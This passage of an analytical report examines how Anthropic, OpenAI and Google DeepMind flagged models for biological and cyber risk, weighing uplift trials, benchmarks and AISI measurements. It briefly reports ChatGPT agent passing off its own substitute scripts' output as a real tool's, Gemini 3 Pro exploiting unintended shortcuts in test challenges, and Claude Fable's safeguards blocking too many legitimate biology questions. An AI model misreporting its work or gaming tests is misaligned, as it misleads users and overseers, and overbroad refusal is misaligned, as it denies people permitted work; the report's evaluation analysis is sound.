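Other tests supported the trial's result, with similar reservations. In one, models worked as agents on two long tasks about acquiring a virus, designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would help rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, taking the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. Most of its improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from the sequence design, so these scores are weaker evidence about laboratory work. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

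Anthropic gave little weight to the Virology Capabilities Test because Sonnet 3.7, which the company had kept under ASL-2, had already beaten the human average on it. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regarded outperforming the average virologist as enough to flag a model.

Outside evaluators contributed substantially to Anthropic's decision. SecureBio helped build the agent tasks, and some of the outside specialists who probed Opus 4 told the company that the model performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic published their remarks in its own report, so their verdict has no separate date.

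Anthropic's evidence had gaps, but most of its competitors offered less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Without that trial, readers would have had only test scores and specialists' opinions.

### Epoch AI's review

Ho and Berg published their review for Epoch AI on 13 June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4. They asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether companies' biological tests in general were strong evidence of danger.

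Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found some of the public ones unconvincing as well as saturated. One asks models to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Anthropic also called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because models had passed the human average. Ho and Berg disagreed, because a top score of 43.8% still left plenty of room to distinguish between models.

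Their second complaint was that Anthropic had not published its trial's marking rubric, so nobody outside the company could tell what a score of 63% meant. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission. Publishing the possible range of scores, for instance, would hardly be dangerous. They were harder on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had not given clear pass marks for any of their biological tests. OpenAI described four tests for o3 and o4-mini, in a section that looked much shorter than those for its previous models, while Anthropic described ten for Opus 4. Critics could find the flaw in Anthropic's upper mark only because the company had published that mark.

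The tests did not require anyone to handle a pipette, keep a culture alive, or obtain equipment without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accepted that the tests barely covered these physical steps, but thought skeptics might overrate manual skill, which virologists do not generally single out as the biggest barrier. They also noted that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests did not rule out that possibility either. The two conclusions are consistent because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The flag therefore depended on how poor the tests were as well as on how capable the model was. A company with better tests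 might have been able to determine whether the same model crossed the capability threshold.

Their reasoning applies to OpenAI's models too. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, and said nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial. OpenAI had rated o4-mini below High two months earlier. Ho and Berg didn't say that OpenAI should have flagged it, but if nobody could rule out the danger for Opus 4, it is hard to see how anyone could have ruled it out for a similar model with fewer published tests.

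### OpenAI's flag for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, was more definite than the company's earlier forecast. It said that OpenAI expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High level, which meant they could help "novice actors with basic relevant training" enough for them to make a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI still placed o3 below that level, but it had already given o3 and other models early versions of the safeguards it was building for High models.

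A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which added a remote web browser and the ability to run code to deep research's skills. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the product as High, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had been on the cusp of the High threshold, that each improvement since then had looked minor, and that a series of minor improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single test showing it.

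A version of ChatGPT agent with web access and no safety training did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's troubleshooting questions. It beat them on the open-ended protocol questions but still scored below the median expert. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent commentary, noted that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

SecureBio saw a slightly bigger change. Eight members of its AI group tried the agent and rated it better than o3 on tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and about the same on other tasks. On ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this exaggerates the general difference. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours looking for dangerous uses.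 They found that the agent could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, which they thought offered "a clearer pathway to potential harm".

The agent also failed in ways that would have hindered an attacker. When it could not install biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's. Seven other experts, invited by OpenAI, thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They warned that its mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person, but they considered a resourceful, persistent novice the real threat.

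OpenAI's flag came 92 days after it had rated o3 below High. SecureBio's April result came about three months before the flag, and at least 78 days before it. SecureBio had published a score without judging whether o3 had reached OpenAI's threshold, so the gap doesn't show that it reached OpenAI's conclusion three months early. OpenAI had also been using SecureBio's questions since at least February, so it may have learned little from the April result.

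If small improvements on o3 were enough to justify flagging ChatGPT agent in July, o3 itself must have been very close to the threshold in April, and OpenAI had no better way of ruling out that o3 had crossed it. The company may have waited partly because its safeguards were not ready, though it did not give that as a reason. Brent and McKelvey judged in June that even GPT-4o could guide a motivated attacker, some weeks before OpenAI's flag and shortly after Anthropic's.

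NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the flag in *Risky Business* as a precautionary step that other developers could copy. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that this was OpenAI's first product with a High classification for biological risk, but overstated the risk by telling readers that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. The company later used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5's reasoning model.

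### Google DeepMind's early warning

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind flagged Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for "CBRN Uplift Level 1", one of the company's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The company said it needed to do more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the CCL itself.

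This was both an early warning and a precautionary flag. The company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, and it released Deep Think with extra protections, including monitoring for misuse and the ability to disable abusive accounts.

Its decision rested mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that the company reported. Its longer written answers were often more detailed, but it did not consistently get past all the crucial steps.

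Outside groups tested the model separately with their own methods and, judging by Google DeepMind's summary, were less worried than the company. Their interim results described some gains in planning and technical ability, along with inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would catch. They had found similar limitations in earlier Gemini models. Google DeepMind did not name the groups or publish their reports, so its summary is the only account of their views.

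### How the three thresholds differ

The flags can look like three companies reaching the same conclusion within about three months, but their thresholds describe different people and different outcomes.

| Developer | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | Obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon | Tools available in 2023 |
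| OpenAI | Novices with "basic relevant training" | Creating a biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "A low-resourced actor" | A substantial increase in ability to cause a "mass casualty event" | No generative AI |

Suppose a model is useful only to people with a doctorate in virology. Someone with that training who works alone in a rented room might well count as "low-resourced", so the model could reach Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching the other two. Now suppose a model triples a chemistry graduate's chance of making a poison that could kill a handful of people, from 1% to 3%. Anthropic might call that significant assistance. The word "enabling" in OpenAI's definition is difficult to apply to someone who still fails 97 times out of 100, and Google DeepMind's definition requires mass casualties.

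Anthropic's wording also varies. Its ASL-3 report refers to obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, while its Opus 4 system card refers to creating or obtaining "and" deploying one. The first version is easier to meet because a model that helped only with production would qualify.

The differences between the three thresholds may matter less in practice than this suggests. Ho and Berg considered them "pretty similar", since each is about meaningful help for people with modest resources and some scientific background. All three companies also gathered evidence mainly on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself, relying instead on the British and American government institutes. The US nuclear security agency tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk and told the company only the general results.

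The decision rules probably affected the timing more. Anthropic's burden-of-proof rule required stronger safeguards on doubt alone. OpenAI's framework had no equivalent rule, so its Safety Advisory Group could describe a model as "on the cusp" in February and again in April without triggering anything. Google DeepMind had a separate alert threshold, so it could issue a warning in August while leaving the main question unanswered.

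## What later evidence said about the biological flags

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised their first biological flags in 2025, nobody had published a large study of whether chatbots help novices with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues released the first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, on 18 February 2026. On its main measure, novices with the leading models of mid-2025 did no better than novices with only the internet. By then Anthropic was also judging its models against a higher threshold, for novel weapons, on which outsiders have published much less.

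### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the trial's main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

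Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

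The main outcome was success at the three middle tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models' effect was somewhere between about −10 and +7 percentage points.

The secondary results were slightly more favourable to the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture was closest to significance, with 68.8% of people with models succeeding, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because it leaves out people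 who dropped out after being randomly assigned to a group and is one of several comparisons. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

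Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Why the trial did not settle the question

The trial was too small for the success rates Active Site observed. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site likewise interprets the data as fairly good evidence against a large effect but too little to pin down a small one.

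Even so, the result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts were a 12% success rate without models and 27% with them. The trial makes a 15-point gain very unlikely for the models and conditions it tested. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), said several people had since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

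In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, experts predicted that a model would match a top team of virologists on a written test years later than one actually did. Here, they expected models to help beginners much more than the models did. The two errors are consistent if the experts overestimated how useful a model that scores well on such a test would be in the laboratory.

None of this shows that the 2025 flags were mistakes. Participants had Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as a precaution. The trial's interval extends to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the result is too imprecise to show that the precaution was unnecessary. That figure cannot be compared with the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the most uplift it would accept in its own trial of attack planning, because Anthropic's trial measured scores on written plans rather than laboratory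 successes.

The trial may also have understated what a more determined user could do. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photo of an unhealthy cell culture is an obvious thing to ask a model about. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result was also soon out of date. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared about nine months after Anthropic's flag.

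The trial doesn't show that the flags were right either. Someone who gets further through a procedure without finishing it has not made a virus. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the full process from start to finish. Hong and colleagues did not judge whether any model had reached a developer's threshold, so they were neither ahead of the companies nor behind them in making that judgment.

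### Other trials of uplift

A smaller laboratory trial had come out two months earlier. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. If o1 made no difference, its group would lead by at least the first-attempt margin about one time in four. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

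This pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. While designing the study, they tried an earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

The effects were much larger on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one coding task each. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears in the abstract as "4.16× more accurate",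 but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Expert virologists had scored about 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored lower than the experts. The models alone scored 49.2% on that test, while novices using them scored 25.3%, so the novices were evidently discarding some good advice or failing to ask for it.

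On a long virology design task, participants with models did no better than those without, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. All participants had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. Some mistakes in running the task make the result less reliable.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, and concludes that safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion is too strong for the protections that companies introduced along with their flags, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, only 11% of participants used it, and most of the other models available predated the flags.

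In the UK AI Security Institute's study of written protocols, models multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.7, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. The institute also says that in its internal studies in real laboratories, novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published neither success rates nor a comparison with people who had only the internet, so its results can't be compared with Active Site's. The link with heavier use may also have a simpler explanation, since people whose experiments are going well get further and have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in cell culture and did not find it.

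### Tests and trials as different kinds of evidence

With help from models of about the same age, novices did several times better on written tasks but not measurably better in laboratory work. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* offers a way to think about such conflicts by ranking evidence about biological risk in four tiers. From least to most convincing, they are theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses involving AI. Evidence is harder to get at each higher tier, and evidence from the top tier would arrive too late to prevent the first disaster.

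SecureBio has some interest in making this argument because it writes tests, but the argument is sound. Like Ho and Berg, it thinks a low score can help rule out a danger, but only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A high score may just mean that the model saw the answers in training.

Trials can mislead too if the tasks are too hard or the participants are the wrong people. Active Site's trial had harder tasks than planned, but SecureBio still considers it the only uplift trial so far that was large enough.

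SecureBio and METR differ slightly on what limits the number of trials. SecureBio emphasises money, putting the cost of a test at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of a well-powered trial in the millions. METR's post lists costs of $1.9 million for Active Site's trial, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but argues that the scarce resource is skilled staff. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year. A test can be rerun on every new model for a fraction of its original cost, and METR's proposal takes advantage of this by using trials only about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

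SecureBio's version of the idea is to search a trial's records for the mistakes that mattered, then write tests for them. SecureBio and RAND researchers did the first part with Active Site's transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published that November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to pick the right fragments from a bank of 17. This step takes no manual skill, so a model ought to be good at it.

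In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right fragments but only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and later used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right fragments and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original figures. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

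Sixty people in the model group requested materials. If all of them had used the right fragments and method and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis weakens the view that the need for tacit knowledge alone protected the world from novices in 2025. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), had argued against that view the week before. The reanalysis also makes the trial a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and only a new trial could show how much more those models help.

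### The threshold for novel weapons

All of this evidence concerns beginners and existing weapons, which fall under Anthropic's CB-1 (chemical and biological) threshold. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the CB-2 danger as "moderately resourced" actors, such as teams with expert backing, creating and using weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced actors do this. It described the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and rated the report's other three dangers very low.

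Anthropic became less sure of its judgments as its models improved. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

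Anthropic's wording on the lower threshold, CB-1, has become firmer in the meantime. The company had "treated" Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is the wording of a precautionary flag. For Mythos 5.1, a version between Mythos 5 and 5.2, it wrote that it judged the model to have them, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The change may only be loose drafting. If Anthropic meant it, the company had moved from being unable to rule out the danger to believing it was real, though no published laboratory trial had shown a model giving novices that much help.

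Anthropic's descriptions of CB-2 have also varied. In February, it asked whether Opus 4.6 could provide uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes CB-2 in terms of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. A model that halved the time a team of specialists needed would meet the first description but might well not meet the second. Under the February wording, Anthropic's remark about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors would have nearly amounted to a flag, though the remark did not specify novel weapons.

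The evidence behind these judgements comes mostly from small groups of experts doing exercises on paper. In a trial that Anthropic reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, and even their best plans were not fully workable. For Mythos 5.1, only three specialists gave feedback on chemical weapons. With groups this small, replacing one or two experts could plausibly change the verdict.

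Anthropic added protections without waiting for CB-2. It limits direct access to its Mythos models to vetted users and sells everyone else a safeguarded version called Claude Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the models' abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity are advanced enough to be misused for dangerous weapons or cyberattacks. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology question as risky, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

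At first the safeguards diverted too many questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the range "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

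Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. SecureBio gives a reason to share that doubt. Test scores tend to rise smoothly, while usefulness can jump once a model passes some point, as happened when coding agents became reliable enough for everyday work. Nobody knows where that point lies in biology, and a company that compares each model with the last could see modest improvements right up to the jump.

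No outside body has published a test of whether any model crosses CB-2. The UK AI Security Institute says it assesses models against companies' own thresholds, but it has not published a verdict on CB-2. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

Two outside tests measured skills that a weapons team might want, but not whether a model could replace the team's rarest expert. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation, built with SecureBio, of whether agents can recreate specialised biological software from partial descriptions. Some developers withhold details of such software to prevent misuse, and that protection would weaken if an agent could fill in the gaps. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity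 Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights a test by an outside firm, Sequitur Research, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

A direct trial would be much harder to run than Active Site's. The METR post pointed out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and research this close to weapons needs stricter oversight. It urged researchers in February 2026 to start piloting such studies immediately.

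## The approach to the first cyber flags: Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI raised the first full cyber flag on 5 February 2026, when it began treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The flag was precautionary, like the biological ones of 2025. Public warnings had been building for most of the previous year. Google DeepMind had reported an early-warning alert by June 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured how fast models were improving at hacking tasks, and in December OpenAI had forecast that its models would soon reach High.

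### Google DeepMind's alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics complained this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. By June, Google DeepMind had published its test results. The model had reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", but not the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself.

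At the time, a model reached that CCL if its help could cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. A separate level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating the attacks. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither level.

Google DeepMind's older capture-the-flag tasks were no longer very useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy tasks and 11 of 13 medium ones, but only 1 of 13 hard ones, so the tasks barely separated it from earlier models. Google DeepMind also thought that a model's failure on the tasks could rule out full automation of attacks but not uplift, because the model might still save a human attacker time on steps that the tasks left out.

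It therefore added 48 challenges from an outside vendor, covering four skills: researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which were at the level of an experienced professional.

Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and earlier models 10 to 30, which probably exaggerates the improvement over those models. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

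Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, the company's next models are unlikely to reach the CCL before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber. The company thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. Unnamed outside groups tested a version from May and found it much better at cyber tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind's own specialists decided whether those findings meant the model had reached a CCL.

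### Later Gemini models

Gemini 3 Pro, the next main model, also reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives it a score of 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges. The model found unintended shortcuts on two of them, but the company's experts concluded that it could probably have solved both properly.

Google DeepMind had expected its models to become too capable for this test and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which the company took to confirm that the model was below the CCL. This result is better evidence about the model's autonomy than about how much it could help an attacker. A model that completes only some stages of an attack could still save a skilled attacker a lot of work, and the company did not report how far Gemini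 3 Pro got.

The CCL's new wording also left out the tenfold cut in costs. A model now reached the CCL by providing enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Assessors therefore had to estimate how many more attacks would follow, or how much worse they would be, which is harder for an outsider to check than a cost. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and other unconventional weapons. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not, but it still reached the alert threshold for cyber.

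In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported stronger cyber capabilities and the same rating, but gave no scores. The model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it once the company accounted for cost, and no better even with a large budget.

Google was more cautious in releasing Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model went first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the Fairwind Program among the model's safeguards. This precaution does not by itself show whether Argon was above or below the CCL.

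### AISI's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years of professional experience, and expert-level tasks require at least ten. The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and an average of 50% by 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

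That last milestone could be reached with a single success, so it does not mean that models had become as good as experts. Models still struggled with long attacks. AISI reported results for the first three of nine flags in one cyber range, testing each flag separately, and success rates remained low on the second and third.

The scores may also understate what a determined attacker could get from a model. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connects a leading model to its tools, and the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points.

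AISI also tracked the length of the tasks that models could complete. In early 2023, models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance with tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. It called the figure an upper bound, meaning that the true doubling time might be shorter.

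AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the calculation. AISI first works out how long each task takes a human expert, by timing people on just over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then has models attempt the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. It uses the success rates to estimate the length of task that each model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

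AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. With only two models, the doubling time would be

months between the models × ln 2 ÷ ln(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon).

If the horizon grew from 15 minutes to an hour in 16 months, for example, it would have doubled twice, once every eight months.

In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, but did not publish the new figure at first. At that rate the horizon grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

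The choice of period may explain some of the revision. The new estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the figures AISI had published with the old estimate went back to early 2023. The choice of period also affected the results of a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both studies suggest that progress sped up.

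By the time AISI published its new estimate, two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded it. They succeeded almost every time on AISI's six longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. With no token limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

### OpenAI's route to High

OpenAI's scores rose even faster. GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These percentages can't be converted into a doubling time, because a small gain in ability can raise the score a lot if many tasks are similarly difficult.

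Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the ability to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently. It tested exploit-finding with professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, complete attacks with a cyber range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications.

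OpenAI set a "canary threshold" on each of three tests. Failing any one could show that a model was below High, but passing all three did not prove that it was High. This worked much like Anthropic's burden-of-proof rule in biology, because once a model passed all three, OpenAI had no test left that could rule out High.

On 18 December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold. The model had OpenAI's best capture-the-flag score so far, partly because it could keep working coherently after filling its short-term memory. But it passed only 8 of 11 cyber-range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI judged it too inconsistent on CVE-Bench. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes would hinder large-scale attacks. It still expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

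That took 49 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the new model was the first to pass all three canary thresholds. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but could no longer rule out that possibility.

The improvement was uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the models differed by about three successes in 102 attempts. If the models were equally good and the attempts independent, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. OpenAI's finding that the new model had become consistent enough therefore relies on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

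The cyber range provides better evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53%). OpenAI had added four of the scenarios since December, and on the original 11 the newer model led by only 10 to 8. However, one of GPT-5.2-Codex's passes had relied on a flaw in the scenario that OpenAI later fixed. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running modified software, found a copy, worked out how it operated and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

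The tests covered some parts of the High definition much better than others.

| Part of the definition | Evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automating complete operations | Passed 12 of 15 range scenarios | One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass |
| "Reasonably hardened targets" | Failed a scenario that locked out intruders who set off too many alarms | The range had no defenders like those of a well-protected network |
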